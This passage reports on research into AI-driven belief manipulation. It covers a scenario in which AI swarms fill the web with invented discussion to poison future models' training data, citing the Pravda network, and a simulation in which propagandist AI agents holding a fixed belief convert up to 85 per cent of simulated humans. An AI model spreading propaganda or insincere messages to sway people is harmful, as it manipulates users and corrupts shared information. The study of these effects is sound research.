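Schroeder and colleagues describe a slower version, in which swarms fill the web with invented discussion and developers train new models on it. They point to the Pravda network as a sign that this has begun. However, in audits, chatbots mostly got Pravda's articles through search rather than training data, so the network is better evidence that someone has tried to influence training than that they have succeeded. Corrections can also reach new models through training, because once a rumour becomes famous, many of the new posts about it will say that it is false.

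Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, simulate people and AI systems that influence one another on a platform like YouTube. The main version has ten AIs and twenty humans. Each is a small program, not a language model, that holds a belief from 0 to 9 and sends out messages, also numbers from 0 to 9, that stand for videos. At each step it receives four messages, and it is more likely to adopt a belief close to its own or from a channel it trusts. Over the generations, the programs change how they choose messages so that they get more views, but they lose points for messages that don't match their own beliefs.

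The researchers let the AIs post more often, adapt faster or have more influence over recommendations. In the propaganda runs, the AIs' beliefs also stayed fixed at 0, one end of the scale.

| Condition | Humans who ended with belief 0 |
|---|---|
| AIs with no advantages | 5% |
| AIs that never gave up belief 0 | 48% |
| The same, with all the other advantages | 49% |
| All advantages, and humans who never changed whom they trusted | 72% |
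| The same, with humans cut off from the influence of most channels | up to 85% |

As the second and third rows show, speed and influence raised the AIs' share of views from a third to more than 80 per cent but added almost nothing to their power to convert. Persistence accounted for nearly all of that power, as it does in the averaging models. Beliefs were spread much more evenly in a larger run with 100 AIs and 200 humans, although the proportion of AIs was the same. Bossens and colleagues attribute this to each agent having more others to learn from. In one set of runs, a stronger penalty for insincere messages reduced the share of converted humans from 38 to 30 per cent.

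These percentages are not forecasts, because the researchers say they can't guarantee that their simulated humans behave like real users, and a third of the accounts on the platform were or could be propagandists. The simulation also covers only half of the loop, the AIs' influence on humans. When the AIs hold permanently to one belief, the humans' posts can't change it, and no developer trains a new AI on those posts. A fuller version would train a second generation of models on what the first generation's audience had written, and would need real data on how often people repeat what a chatbot tells them.
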